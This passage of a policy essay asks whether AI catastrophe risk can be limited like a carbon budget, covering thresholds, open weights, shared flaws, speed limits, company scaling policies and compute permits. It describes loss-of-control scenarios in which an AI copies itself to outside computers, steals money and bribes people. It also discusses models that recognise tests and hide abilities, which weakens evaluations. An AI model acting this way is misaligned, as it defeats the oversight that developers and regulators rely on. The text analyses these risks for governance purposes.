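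The comparison with greenhouse gases is loose because the disruptions in the scenario make each other worse, while tonnes of CO2 add up. Suppose that each of five kinds of disruption removes 5 percent of society's capacity to recover, and that each pair removes another 3 percent by interacting. All five together remove 55 percent, of which 25 percent is direct and 30 percent comes from their ten pairs. The first kind to arrive removes 5 percent, while the last removes 17 percent because it also interacts with the other four.

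A budget could still account for that if someone knew how much society could take, as engineers know a bridge's breaking point, but Kasirzadeh leaves the values of the critical thresholds to other work. The paper also allows for partial recoveries, so past disruptions would not persist as CO2 does. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms by saying that regulators in each sector could watch for warning signs and share data, as financial regulators do. This is a good case for monitoring, but it doesn't provide a total to stay under.

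Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose influence more slowly, without a sudden collapse. People influence the economy, culture and the state by voting and choosing what to buy, and also because these systems need their work and thought. Both kinds of influence weaken as AI replaces human labour and judgement. Companies need fewer workers and human managers, AI produces more of what people read and watch, and governments can function with less cooperation from citizens. For instance, a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to workers than one that relies on income tax. Each loss makes the others harder to resist, and people may eventually be unable to reverse them.

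If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the quantity to limit would be the share of important work and decisions that no longer needs people, rather than copy-months. A million copies that help people do their jobs could leave human influence intact, while far fewer that replace officials and managers could remove much of it.

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both accounts include only feedback that reinforces the danger. People who see their jobs or influence disappearing would organise, and governments might slow or reverse the change. Expectations can also change the outcome. A sound bank can fail if its customers expect it to and withdraw their money, and fear of what AI will do could similarly cause serious conflict before AI is capable of doing it. On this view, the same amount of AI use could lead to very different outcomes, so path independence fails.

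*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online reply, guesses that gradual disempowerment is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. It suggests that people could deal with the problems as they emerge, and that handing decisions to well-aligned AI might be an improvement, since humans are often selfish and incompetent. Defenders of the disempowerment view answer that an AI system can do exactly what its developer wants and still serve companies or states that no longer serve people.

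I find the suggestion of responding later convincing for the early stages, when voters and workers still have leverage, but much weaker for the late stages, because by then the people who would have to respond have lost influence. Neither side has data on when the late stages would begin.

### Harm per conversation

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring a rate of harm. Its research team, two of whom also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, used a privacy-preserving tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could leave users with false beliefs, replace users' moral judgements with the model's, or lead users to act against their own values. The most common severe problem, a distorted picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. At a rate of one in a thousand, a billion conversations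 a week would include a million with this problem.

Some users adopted conspiracy theories that the model had confirmed, and acted on them. Others sent personal messages it had written and later regretted it. But Sharma and colleagues could seldom see what people did after a conversation, so they mostly measured the potential for harm.

Their results also suggest that the harm per conversation varies. Rates were substantially higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Among user-rated conversations, moderate or severe cases appeared to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though this could reflect a change in who gave ratings. Users also gave these conversations higher ratings than average, so companies that train models on user ratings could make the problem worse.

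These figures are not enough to calculate a conversion rate from use to H, because they describe one company's chatbot and mostly personal harms, and nobody knows how such harms relate to a catastrophe. Counts of more serious incidents would not be enough either, because calculating a rate also requires knowing the amount of use, and Röttger and colleagues found very little public information on how many people use each model.

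### Withdrawing a model

How long a deployed model remains dangerous depends on who holds its weights, the file of numbers that training produces. The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers send requests to it. If the developer discovers a dangerous flaw, it can switch the model off for everyone, unless someone has stolen the weights. A developer that has published the weights can stop distributing them and offer a corrected version, but it can't delete the copies that other people have made.

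Open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka put the gap at about three months, based on benchmark scores. In October, Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. If these gaps persist, a capability that one company can withdraw today will be permanently available for anyone to download by the middle of next year.

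A budget would have to treat publishing weights as an irreversible addition, because nobody could stop the later use. Suppose a model adds 0.001 to H for each month of widespread use. If its developer hosts it and withdraws it after a year, the total is 0.012. If the developer publishes the weights and use continues at the same level for five years, the total is 0.06. If use instead halves every year as people switch to better models, the total approaches 0.024. The regulator would have to deduct the whole expected amount from the budget on the day of release.

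An open model's file is more likely to last than the danger it poses. Running the model takes chips, which wear out or get moved to other work, and defenders may learn to block the attacks it makes possible. An old open model could become nearly harmless, or more dangerous if someone found a better way to use it.

Open-weight models are also the hardest to count. Röttger and colleagues reasonably leave out people who run a model only for themselves, because including them would barely change a count in the millions. But these private copies matter most for a catastrophe that needs only one malicious user with one copy.

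### Whether copies fail separately or together

Counting copies assumes that each one adds its own risk. Suppose 10,000 copies of a model are running, and each has a 1 percent chance of a serious failure. If the copies fail independently, the number of failures will average 100 and almost always fall between 70 and 130. Now suppose instead that the model has a 1 percent chance of containing a hidden flaw that would make every copy fail. The average is again 100, but there is a 99 percent chance of no failures and a 1 percent chance of 10,000.

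| | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of at least one failure | almost 100% | 1% |
| Chance of 5,000 or more failures | almost 0% | 1% |
| Average number of failures with 20,000 copies | 200 | 200 |
| Chance of at least one failure with 20,000 copies | almost 100% | 1% |

Independent failures are far more dangerous than a shared flaw if a single failed copy could cause a catastrophe. If a catastrophe would require thousands of copies to fail at once, for example to overwhelm the people who repair the damage, only the shared flaw is a threat.

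A budget suits independent failures when each is rare. If each copy of a system has a one in 10 million chance of causing a catastrophe in a month, 10,000 copies add 0.001 to H every month, and 20,000 copies add 0.002. Risk from a shared flaw doesn't grow in proportion to the number of copies. Suppose a flaw has a 1 percent chance of making every copy fail. If one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, the first copy adds the full 1 percent risk and further copies add none. If a catastrophe takes 5,000 failures, the 5,000th copy adds all of the risk.

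Copies of a model have identical weights, so they share any flaws left by training, though they may not fail at the same time because each meets different situations. Models from different developers can also share flaws. Mehta lists possible causes, including common base models, overlapping training data, the same cloud providers and third-party tools, and staff who move between companies. A regulator could look for cases where the same method of bypassing safeguards works against two or more developers' systems within a short period. Mehta acknowledges that the measurements needed to track these connections don't exist yet.

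Shared flaws also make a good safety record less informative. If 10,000 copies run for a year without a failure, and failures are independent, we can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about one in 40,000 copy-months. But suppose a flaw shared by all the copies has a 1 percent chance of existing and, if it exists, a 5 percent chance of appearing each month. After a year without a failure, the chance that it exists has fallen only to about 0.54 percent. Running more copies would help only if it made the flaw more likely to appear.

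### Limiting speed instead of the total

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) argue in *Technology Speed Limits* for limiting how fast a company scales up a technology. People learn about a new technology by using it, which risks harm they can't undo, and by waiting, which delays any benefits. A fixed total doesn't account for either kind of learning, because it is set before the evidence arrives.

In a simplified example, a company can deploy up to 10 units of a technology over two years and can't withdraw any of them. There is a 75 percent chance that the technology is good, in which case each unit benefits society by 1 a year. Otherwise each unit harms society by 2 a year. If the company deploys at least one unit in the first year, everyone learns before the second year whether the technology is good.

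Deploying 10 units immediately gives an expected benefit of 10 × (0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 2) = 2.5 a year, or 5 over two years. Deploying one unit first gives 0.25 in the first year. In the second year the company expands to 10 units only if the technology is good, for an expected benefit of 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 2 = 7 and a two-year total of 7.25.

The company might still prefer to deploy everything at once. Suppose it receives the full benefit if the technology is good but bears only a quarter of the loss if it is bad. Deploying 10 units immediately is then worth 12.5 to the company, and starting with one is worth 8. A permanent cap of 10 units would allow the immediate deployment, and society would get 5. A permanent cap of one unit would give society 0.5. A cap of one unit in the first year, rising to 10 if the evidence is good, would give society 7.25.

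Koh and Sanguanmoo call this an adaptive speed limit. At each point, the regulator works out how far it would scale up the technology if the decision were its own, given what it knows, and lets the company go up to that level. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy has a better worst case when the regulator doesn't know what the company will learn or how much of the harm the company will bear.

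The worst case is a company that knows no more than the regulator. The regulator can then do no better than control the technology directly, and the speed limit achieves the same result. A company that knows more may stay below the limit. Because it cares less than society about the harm, any reason it has to hold back is at least as strong for society. When the technology has a finite number of levels, the speed limit is also the only policy that provides this worst-case guarantee and that the regulator would never have reason to abandon along the way.

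Koh and Sanguanmoo's model can also include safety work that makes a dangerous technology safe over time, which is another reason to wait. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case for faster progress assumes that the hazard is known, so neither argument refutes the other. Koh and Sanguanmoo don't say where the limits should be or how governments would enforce them. With hindsight, they judge that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, because people have learned a great deal from further scaling and it hasn't caused significant harm.

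The argument assumes that deployment is hard to reverse. If a developer could withdraw a hosted model without disruption, starting small would protect society much less, because the developer could undo a mistake. But withdrawal would disrupt customers who have rebuilt their businesses around the model, so hosted models only partly fit this assumption. Published weights fit it best, but nobody can control how many copies run after release. A speed limit would therefore have to require a period of hosted use before the weights are released.

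A small trial may not reveal every problem. A flaw that appears only when thousands of copies interact would not show up in a trial of a hundred, however long it lasted. Other side effects take years to appear, however many copies are in use. A regulator that raised the limit after each month without visible problems would miss both kinds of problem.

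## Setting a limit when a single system could cross a danger threshold

Limiting the number of copies of an AI system in use protects people only if the danger grows with that number. In many of the scenarios that worry researchers most, one copy is enough to cause a catastrophe. On the threshold view, only systems above a certain capability can cause a catastrophe, and one such system is enough. The world's total AI use, compute and chips would then matter only because they make it more likely that someone builds such a system.

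*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) gives a mathematical model of this idea. It describes an AI system by one number, such as how misaligned it is (how far it pursues goals its developers did not intend), and by a parameter that can rise. While the parameter is below a critical value, the number has a stable resting point near zero and returns there if disturbed, like a marble in a bowl. Above the critical value, the resting point vanishes and the number jumps far from zero. Two systems with almost the same parameter can therefore end up in very different states.

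A budget is still possible when risk jumps suddenly at a threshold, just as a bridge that could collapse suddenly can have a weight limit. But nobody knows where the threshold is for AI, and researchers disagree about whether a fixed one exists.

### Why one system might be enough

AI systems that do AI research could turn a small lead into one that nobody can close. The leader might eventually be able to disable its rivals' weapons and computers before they could respond. Researchers call this a decisive strategic advantage. Until the leader has it, an attack invites retaliation, so a lead that is almost large enough is worth much less than one that is large enough. In his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom gives a Cold War parallel. Missile submarines made a nuclear first strike less attractive because neither side could find and destroy the other's fleet. A technology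 for tracking submarines could have removed that protection, and mutual fear might then have started a war.

Escape from control is another candidate for the threshold. If a system copies itself to computers its developers don't control and stays hidden there, they can no longer switch it off and correct their mistakes. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) collects scenarios of this kind and estimates their cost. It puts the cost at about $3 billion for a scenario in which a system breaks into other computers to run copies of itself, steals billions of dollars and bribes people to approve its code. For scenarios that end in extinction or permanent disempowerment, the estimate is about $540 trillion, or 180,000 times as much. A system would therefore cross the threshold only if it escaped and was also capable of causing enormous harm.

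Misuse can happen without a race or an escape. Bostrom imagines that a semi-skilled team of five could build a weapon in a year. If the weapon is a nuclear bomb of a few kilotons, the great majority of cities would probably survive. If it is a pathogen that can kill billions from a single release, civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because only one team has to succeed. An AI system that supplied the missing expertise for the pathogen would cross the threshold even if its other abilities were unremarkable.

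Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis extends this worry to technology in general. According to the hypothesis, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone opposes, no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems, and motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

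### How safeguards and access move the threshold

The condition in Bostrom's hypothesis points to the main objection to defining a threshold by capability alone, which is that the same invention could devastate one world but not a better protected one.

Access is the simplest example. Suppose each person who can use a certain model has a one in a million chance of both wanting to carry out a catastrophic attack with it and succeeding. If 10,000 vetted researchers have access, the probability of an attack is about 1 percent. With no change in the model's capabilities, the probability rises to 63 percent with a million users and almost 100 percent with ten million.

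*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats capability and weak safeguards as two of several conditions for an AI system to cause an existential catastrophe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI development doesn't carry a fixed chance of disaster. He says misuse depends on which safeguards developers install and how they test them, while loss of control depends on how carefully they train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Amodei runs Anthropic, which builds such systems, so he has an interest in this view, though it may still be right.

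How dangerous a system is also depends on the state of the world, which can change. Bostrom describes vulnerabilities that open when someone discovers a cheap way to cause harm and close when protection becomes affordable. A model that could design a pandemic virus would be less dangerous if vaccines could be produced very quickly.

There could still be a threshold, but it would apply to the gap between capability and protection. The objection is strongest for misuse, where content filters, vetted access and public health measures can all help, and weakest for a system far more capable than the people guarding it, which might defeat any safeguard they chose.

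### Limits when nobody knows where the threshold is

Economists have studied similar problems in pollution and resource use since the 1970s. *Regulating Activities with Catastrophic Environmental Effects* (Cropper, 1976) defined a catastrophe as an unforeseen event that cuts a society's consumption to zero. The loss could be temporary, as with radioactive pollution from a power plant, or permanent, as when people accidentally exhaust a resource that has no substitute. *Consumption/pollution tradeoffs in an environment vulnerable to pollution-related catastrophic collapse* (Clarke and Reed, 1994) assumed that the risk of irreversible collapse depends on the concentration of pollution and never falls as the concentration rises. This is a state hazard because the risk continues as long as the pollution remains.

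Tsur and Zemel (1996), in *Accounting for global warming risks*, modeled a different kind of uncertainty, in which a certain level of pollution triggers the disaster but planners don't know what that level is. Tsur and Zemel (2012), in *Dynamic and stochastic analysis of environmental and natural resources*, explain that if planners survived a higher level in the past, they know the present one is safe, so the hazard rate is zero. Only raising pollution to a level they have never tried carries any risk.

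Suppose an AI danger threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10 on some capability scale, and crossing it would cause an immediate catastrophe. If the frontier has reached 4 safely, the threshold must be above 4, and it is equally likely to be anywhere in the remaining 6 units. Staying at 4 adds no risk, however long the frontier stays there. Moving to 5 covers one of the 6 units, so it carries a one in six chance of catastrophe. If nothing happens, 5 units remain, and moving to 6 carries a one in five chance.

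The probability of surviving to level F is (10 − F)/10, so the cumulative hazard is

H = −ln(1 − F/10)

The hazard per unit of capability is 1/(10 − F), where F is the frontier's capability. Moving the frontier from 4 to 5 raises the cumulative hazard H by ln(6/5), or 0.182, so the risk is 1 − e^(−0.182), or one in six. The hazard doesn't depend on time, so it is a step hazard. If the frontier instead moves to 4.5, pauses for a year, and then moves to 5, the two steps carry risks of 1/12 and 1/11. The chance of surviving both is 11/12 × 10/11 = 5/6, the same as for a single jump. Going back to 3 and later returning to 5 would add no risk, because only new capability records count.

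A regulator who would accept a further 10 percent chance of catastrophe could let the frontier rise by 0.6, to 4.6. This limit depends heavily on the regulator's initial beliefs about the threshold.

| Belief at the start | Risk from 0 to 1 | Risk from 4 to 5 | Risk from 9 to 10 | Limit for a 10% risk, starting from 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The threshold is certainly between 0 and 10 | 10% | 17% | 100% | 4.6 |
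| 50% chance of no threshold, otherwise between 0 and 10 | 5% | 6% | 9% | 5.6 |
| A hazard of 0.1 per unit, with no upper end | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 5.05 |

In the middle row, surviving to 4 raises the chance of there being no threshold, from 50 to 62.5 percent. The next step is still slightly riskier than the first, because any threshold that exists must now lie in a narrower range. With the beliefs in the last row, survival provides no information about the next step. No data can yet show which row is closest to the truth.

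Economists usually set the limit by weighing the risk of another step against its benefit. Suppose each unit of capability brings a lasting benefit worth 1, a catastrophe does harm worth 8, and the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10. If the world has safely reached level F, the expected harm from advancing is 8/(10 − F) per unit, which equals the benefit at F = 2. A world below 2 should advance to 2 and stop. A world already at 4 should stay there, because advancing would bring expected harm of about 1.33 per unit, more than the benefit, while retreating to 2 would give up two units of benefit without reducing the risk.

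Tsur and Zemel's 1996 paper gives a general version of this result. There is a range of pollution levels at which the best policy is to hold pollution steady, whereas planners who ignore the risk find only one such level. For AI, this gives some support to proposals to freeze the frontier wherever it is. If a catastrophe's damage is 10 or more on this scale, as it surely would be for human extinction, advancing isn't worth the risk at any level.

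Planners may also learn about the threshold as they go. *Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014) simulated a policymaker who learns where a tipping point might be by observing how the climate responds in each period. The possibility of tipping lowered the optimal peak temperature by up to 0.5 °C.

These results assume that the threshold is fixed, but it could fall if criminals learn to bypass safeguards or if someone leaks a model's weights. Suppose the frontier stays at 4 while the threshold falls by 0.1 a month. Each month has the same effect as an advance of 0.1, so the first month carries a risk of 0.1/6, or 1.7 percent. After a year the total risk is 1.2/6, or 20 percent, even though the frontier has not moved. A falling threshold therefore turns step hazard into state hazard. If better defences raised the threshold by 0.1 a month, the frontier could advance at that speed without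 adding risk. A regulator who could measure protection should therefore raise and lower the limit to match.

### One shared threshold or many separate draws

In the one-in-six example, all developers share one threshold, so only the company that sets a new record adds risk, and it takes that risk on everyone's behalf.

Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey balls are mixed or moderately harmful ones, and a black ball is an invention that destroys the civilisation that draws it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent things. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

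If each of 100 new AI systems independently has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the probability that all of them are safe is 0.99^100, or 37 percent, so the probability of catastrophe is 63 percent. If the systems instead share one danger threshold, and there is a 1 percent chance that it lies below their level, the probability of catastrophe is 1 percent.

A regulator can budget independent draws. To keep the total risk below 10 percent, it could allow 10 systems at 1 percent each, or 105 systems at 0.1 percent each. A draw adds the same amount to H no matter who makes it or when, and nobody can undo it. In these respects, a count of draws resembles tonnes of CO2 more closely than training compute or frontier capability does.

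Deciding what counts as a draw is difficult. Bostrom's urn contains ideas, so a company that repeats a known training method has probably drawn nothing new. A new method might be a draw even if the resulting model is small. If a regulator counted models, developers could combine several risky changes in one model to use fewer draws. The budget could also run out quickly. Epoch AI's capability index listed 17 models released between 9 June and 2 August 2026, and if each had been a draw, a budget of 10 would have lasted about a month.

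The truth could also lie between the two cases. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that current training methods are harmless, and a 50 percent chance that each new system has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The average risk is again 1 percent per system, but the chance that at least one of 100 systems causes a catastrophe is now 43 percent. If all 100 were safe, the chance that the methods are dangerous would fall from 50 to 12 percent, and the risk from the next system would fall to about 0.2 percent. A regulator could then reasonably allow more systems. If the risk were known to be 1 percent for every system, 100 safe ones would not justify any increase.

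Whether systems share one danger threshold or each carry a separate risk probably depends on the kind of danger. Help with a biological weapon looks more like a shared threshold, because models of similar ability would give a malicious user similar help, although each badly protected model widens access. Misaligned goals look more like a separate risk for each system, since each training run could go wrong in its own way.

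### Whether anyone can see a safe crossing

A crossing is easy to recognise as safe only if any harm would follow at once. A stolen model might sit unused for months, a terrorist group would need time to make a weapon, and a system that intended to escape might wait for a better opportunity. In *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, Liski and Salanié (2026) give the example of the Greenland ice sheet, which may already have passed the temperature at which its melting speeds up dramatically. They use the term "the legacy of the past" for the probability that past actions have already triggered a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet.

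Suppose the frontier jumps from 4 to 5, and that a catastrophe, once triggered, takes an average of 12 months to arrive, with the same chance of arriving in each month that remains. The legacy starts at one in six. After t months without a catastrophe, it is

legacy = e^(−t/12) / (e^(−t/12) + 5)

This gives 10.8 percent after six months, 6.9 percent after a year and 2.6 percent after two years. In the first month, the probability that a catastrophe arrives is about 1.3 percent, even if the frontier stays at 5. This would look like state hazard to an observer, but a freeze could not remove it, because the jump has already caused it. A jump made last month leaves a higher legacy than the same jump made a year ago.

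How planners should respond to a high legacy depends on whether retreating would reduce the damage. If it would, Liski and Salanié find that the best policy can be to cut back sharply, wait, and return to the old record if nothing happens. If retreating would help little, a higher legacy leads planners to take more risk, because a catastrophe is probably coming and they might as well enjoy the benefits first. When Liski and Salanié apply this to a carbon budget of unknown size, they find that the best budget is unlimited if the legacy is high enough.

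For AI, retreating would mean temporarily withdrawing the newest systems. That could help if a hosted model had a hidden flaw, but not if someone had already stolen its weights. The fatalistic policy relies on the assumption that a catastrophe is inevitable once triggered, but developers who might still find and fix the flaw have a good reason to stop and look for it.

Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Acting in the Darkness*, assume that passing a tipping point raises the probability of a catastrophe without making one certain. Survival is then evidence that the tipping point is further off, but weaker evidence than in the one in six example. In a model by Tankov (2025), planners detect the crossing only through noisy measurements, and the best climate policy alternates between strong and weak cuts as the public's view of the risk changes. AI limits based on the latest test results might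 similarly alternate between strict and loose.

Tests could reveal danger sooner than waiting would, but only if models behave the same way in tests as elsewhere. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists several limitations of the company's assessment. Its models may have stronger hidden abilities and recognise tests more often than the company believes, and dangerous abilities may change suddenly with scale.

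Suppose a test catches 90 percent of systems past the threshold and never flags a safe one. If a system has a one in six chance of being past the threshold, passing the test lowers that to 2 percent. But if half of the dangerous systems recognise the test and behave safely during it, passing lowers the chance only to 10 percent. A second test of the same kind would lower the 2 percent to 0.2 percent, but the 10 percent only to 9 percent, because the systems that recognised the first test would also recognise the second.

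### Thresholds and margins in current frameworks

Several AI companies have published frameworks that set capability thresholds. These frameworks usually require stronger safeguards once a system reaches a threshold, so the companies already assume that danger depends on safeguards as well as capability.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. It committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The 2025 text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* included a margin, allowing the company to deploy a model without stronger safeguards only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. How far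 that was remained a matter of judgement.

Other companies handle the margin differently. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework uses early-warning tests with alert levels that should warn when a model may reach a critical capability before the next round of testing. OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires safeguards before release for models at the lower of its two capability levels, and also during development for models at the higher one.

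Anthropic has since moved away from firm limits. Version 3.0 of its policy, released on 24 February 2026, dropped the unilateral commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) said the new version was meant to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the ninth version since 2023 and the fifth this year, has been in force since July. It separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own safety roadmap and provides for risk reports and external review.

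Anthropic has also revised some of the thresholds. The August risk report lists changes to two of them, for novel biological and chemical weapons and for the automation of AI research. Moving a threshold is reasonable when evidence shows it was in the wrong place. But a company will be tempted to move one that its models are about to reach. And if harm may be delayed, a period without harm is weak evidence that the old threshold was too strict.

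The threshold for AI research concerns AI assistance that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic declared on 10 November that it had met this threshold. The company said it based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on its current ones. In a document dated the previous day, it assessed that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, but described this assessment as uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. Declaring a threshold met in advance is one way to leave a margin, but it depends on the company's own forecast.

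On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the aim is to let safety and security measures keep up with development. Pausing releases limits access but doesn't by itself stop a company from training a more capable model, so a model could still cross a danger threshold inside the company.

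The European Union addresses margins in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 that developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to models that the EU considers a systemic risk, usually because of their training compute. Companies that sign it must define measurable tiers of capability for each major danger: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. At least one tier for each danger must be one that the model hasn't reached. Companies must also add a safety margin to allow for improvements after testing, tests that miss some of a model's capabilities, and safeguards that work less well than expected.

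The code doesn't specify how large the margin should be, but Epoch AI's index gives a rough idea of what the margin might need to cover. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, a company that tests every three months could miss a rise of 3.5 points between tests. Uncertainty in a leading model's score adds about 3.2 points, for a total margin of 6.7 points, or nearly six months of progress. This doesn't include improvements that users make after release, or any error in the location of the threshold.

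Each company also chooses where its tiers begin, so two companies may stop at different levels. If all companies face the same danger threshold, the one with the most permissive tiers determines the risk for everyone.

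## Dividing a limit among companies and countries

Governments could agree on a common limit and divide it up, as climate negotiators try to do with CO2, instead of leaving each company to choose its own danger tiers. Dividing a carbon budget is politically hard but physically simple, because a tonne of CO2 causes the same warming whoever emits it. If two countries are each allotted 50 Gt and one emits 30 while the other emits 70, the planet warms as much as if both had emitted 50.

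The 130 Gt left for 1.5 °C would come to about 16 tonnes each if shared equally among 8.2 billion people. Shares based on past emissions would favour rich countries. The method of division matters a great deal to the people concerned but doesn't change the amount of warming.

Because one emitter's cut offsets another's excess, emitters can also trade. Suppose a steelworks would have to spend €100 to avoid a tonne of CO2 and a power station only €20. If the power station cuts an extra tonne and sells its permit to the steelworks for €60, both are €40 better off and total emissions stay the same. The European Union has run a market like this since 2005. Regulators issued too many permits at first and the price crashed, but they later tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have fallen by about 47 percent. Cheaper renewable power also contributed to the fall.

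### Permits for compute

That history comes from Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a February 2026 World Economic Forum article that proposes a similar market for AI. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes, cap the total compute available for them in a given period, and issue permits that developers could trade. Cloud providers already log and bill computing by the chip-hour, so the regulator would have a way to measure compute use. Some of the money from permit auctions could pay for auditors and testing facilities in countries that have none.

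The permits would be weighted by risk. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards, and the result would determine a multiplier for the permits it needs. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need permits for only 5 × 10^25 FLOP with a multiplier of 0.5, but 2 × 10^26 FLOP with a multiplier of 2. Developers would therefore save money by improving their safeguards.

Christoph warns against pushing the comparison with carbon too far, since "Compute is not harm", and would combine permits with other measures, such as evaluations and incident reports. Christoph also expects it to be hard to define high-stakes runs, to stop developers from splitting their work to stay below the thresholds, and to keep governments from using the monitoring system to spy on private companies.

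Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, want a market for a different purpose. They want to make AI companies more efficient, so that they use less electricity and so that universities and small firms can compete. They mainly target the compute that companies use to run models. They estimate that a typical question to a model with half a trillion parameters takes about 8 × 10^14 FLOP. At 2.5 billion questions a day, OpenAI would use about 7 × 10^26 FLOP a year. They mention catastrophe only in passing, as something they think would be less likely if a handful of companies didn't dominate the field.

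Bornstein and Bedi's aim can conflict with limiting danger. They argue that American export rules, which denied Chinese developers the best chips, pushed companies such as DeepSeek to find cheaper methods. They count this as a success, and it is one for energy use. But a cap on training compute could similarly push developers to find better algorithms, which would let them train more capable models under the same cap.

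The way carbon markets hand out permits would cause further problems if applied to compute. Most markets give permits away, partly to stop companies from moving to countries with weaker rules. Under grandfathering, each company gets permits for a fixed fraction of its past emissions. For compute, that would give the largest share to the companies that have trained the largest models. Under benchmarking, a steelmaker's allowance depends on its output and an efficient rate of emissions per tonne. A developer's allowance would similarly grow with its output, so the total would no longer be fixed in advance.

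### How trading can defeat the purpose

Suppose the world caps training compute at 10^28 FLOP a year and issues 100 permits of 10^26 each. If 100 companies use one permit each, the largest new model takes 10^26 FLOP. If one company buys all the permits, it can train a single model with 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times as much, and the world still stays within its cap. That model would be more capable than any of the smaller ones, whereas a given amount of emissions causes the same warming whether it comes from one factory or many.

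Trading makes this outcome more likely. Christoph expects the market to move permits to their highest-value uses, but a company that hopes to own the most capable system in the world may value the hundredth permit more than the first, and it can outbid companies that want to train ordinary models. The safety discount could make the problem worse, because a buyer with all 100 permits and a multiplier of 0.5 could train a model with 2 × 10^28 FLOP.

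A regulator could fix this by making the multiplier rise with the size of the run. If a run of n × 10^26 FLOP needed n permits for every 10^26 FLOP, it would need n² permits, and even someone who held all 100 permits could not do a run larger than 10^27 FLOP. The permit system would then implicitly cap the size of each run, and the regulator could just as well set that cap openly.

Carbon markets can also work with late enforcement. Christoph would use random audits and rising penalties to make evasion more expensive than compliance. If auditors catch a factory a year late, it can buy permits for its excess, and someone else emits less. But buying permits can't undo a company's training of a system past a danger threshold if auditors discover it a year late.

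### Ceilings on single runs

Three proposals cap each training run directly. Each proposal sets the same cap for every developer, and the cap doesn't need to be divided because one country's run doesn't reduce what another country is allowed.

The oldest proposal is a draft treaty in Miotti (2023), *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. Governments would ban anyone from building, owning or using an AI system above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP. Developers of systems between that and a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP would have to show that they follow safety rules, such as those on security and outside audits.

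In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) keep the 10^24 FLOP ceiling and add many more controls. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that thinks superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task) would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it soon. Under their proposed agreement, a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site had approved it in writing, and it could use only techniques on an approved list.

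Unlike Miotti, they let people keep using existing models. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP, and the weights of many are public, so governments couldn't stop people from running them. Governments could still limit how much people improve them, so the proposal would cap further training of older models at 10^23 FLOP. Owners would also have to keep any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their peak speed, they would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24.

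Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They chose 10^24 operations as a cautious guess, a third of the 3 × 10^24 that DeepSeek used to train V3.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes a training limit a thousand times higher, 10^27 FLOP, in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Keep the Future Human (2025). Bornstein and Bedi wrote in January 2026 that the leading models were approaching that figure, so the largest developers may have reached it since.

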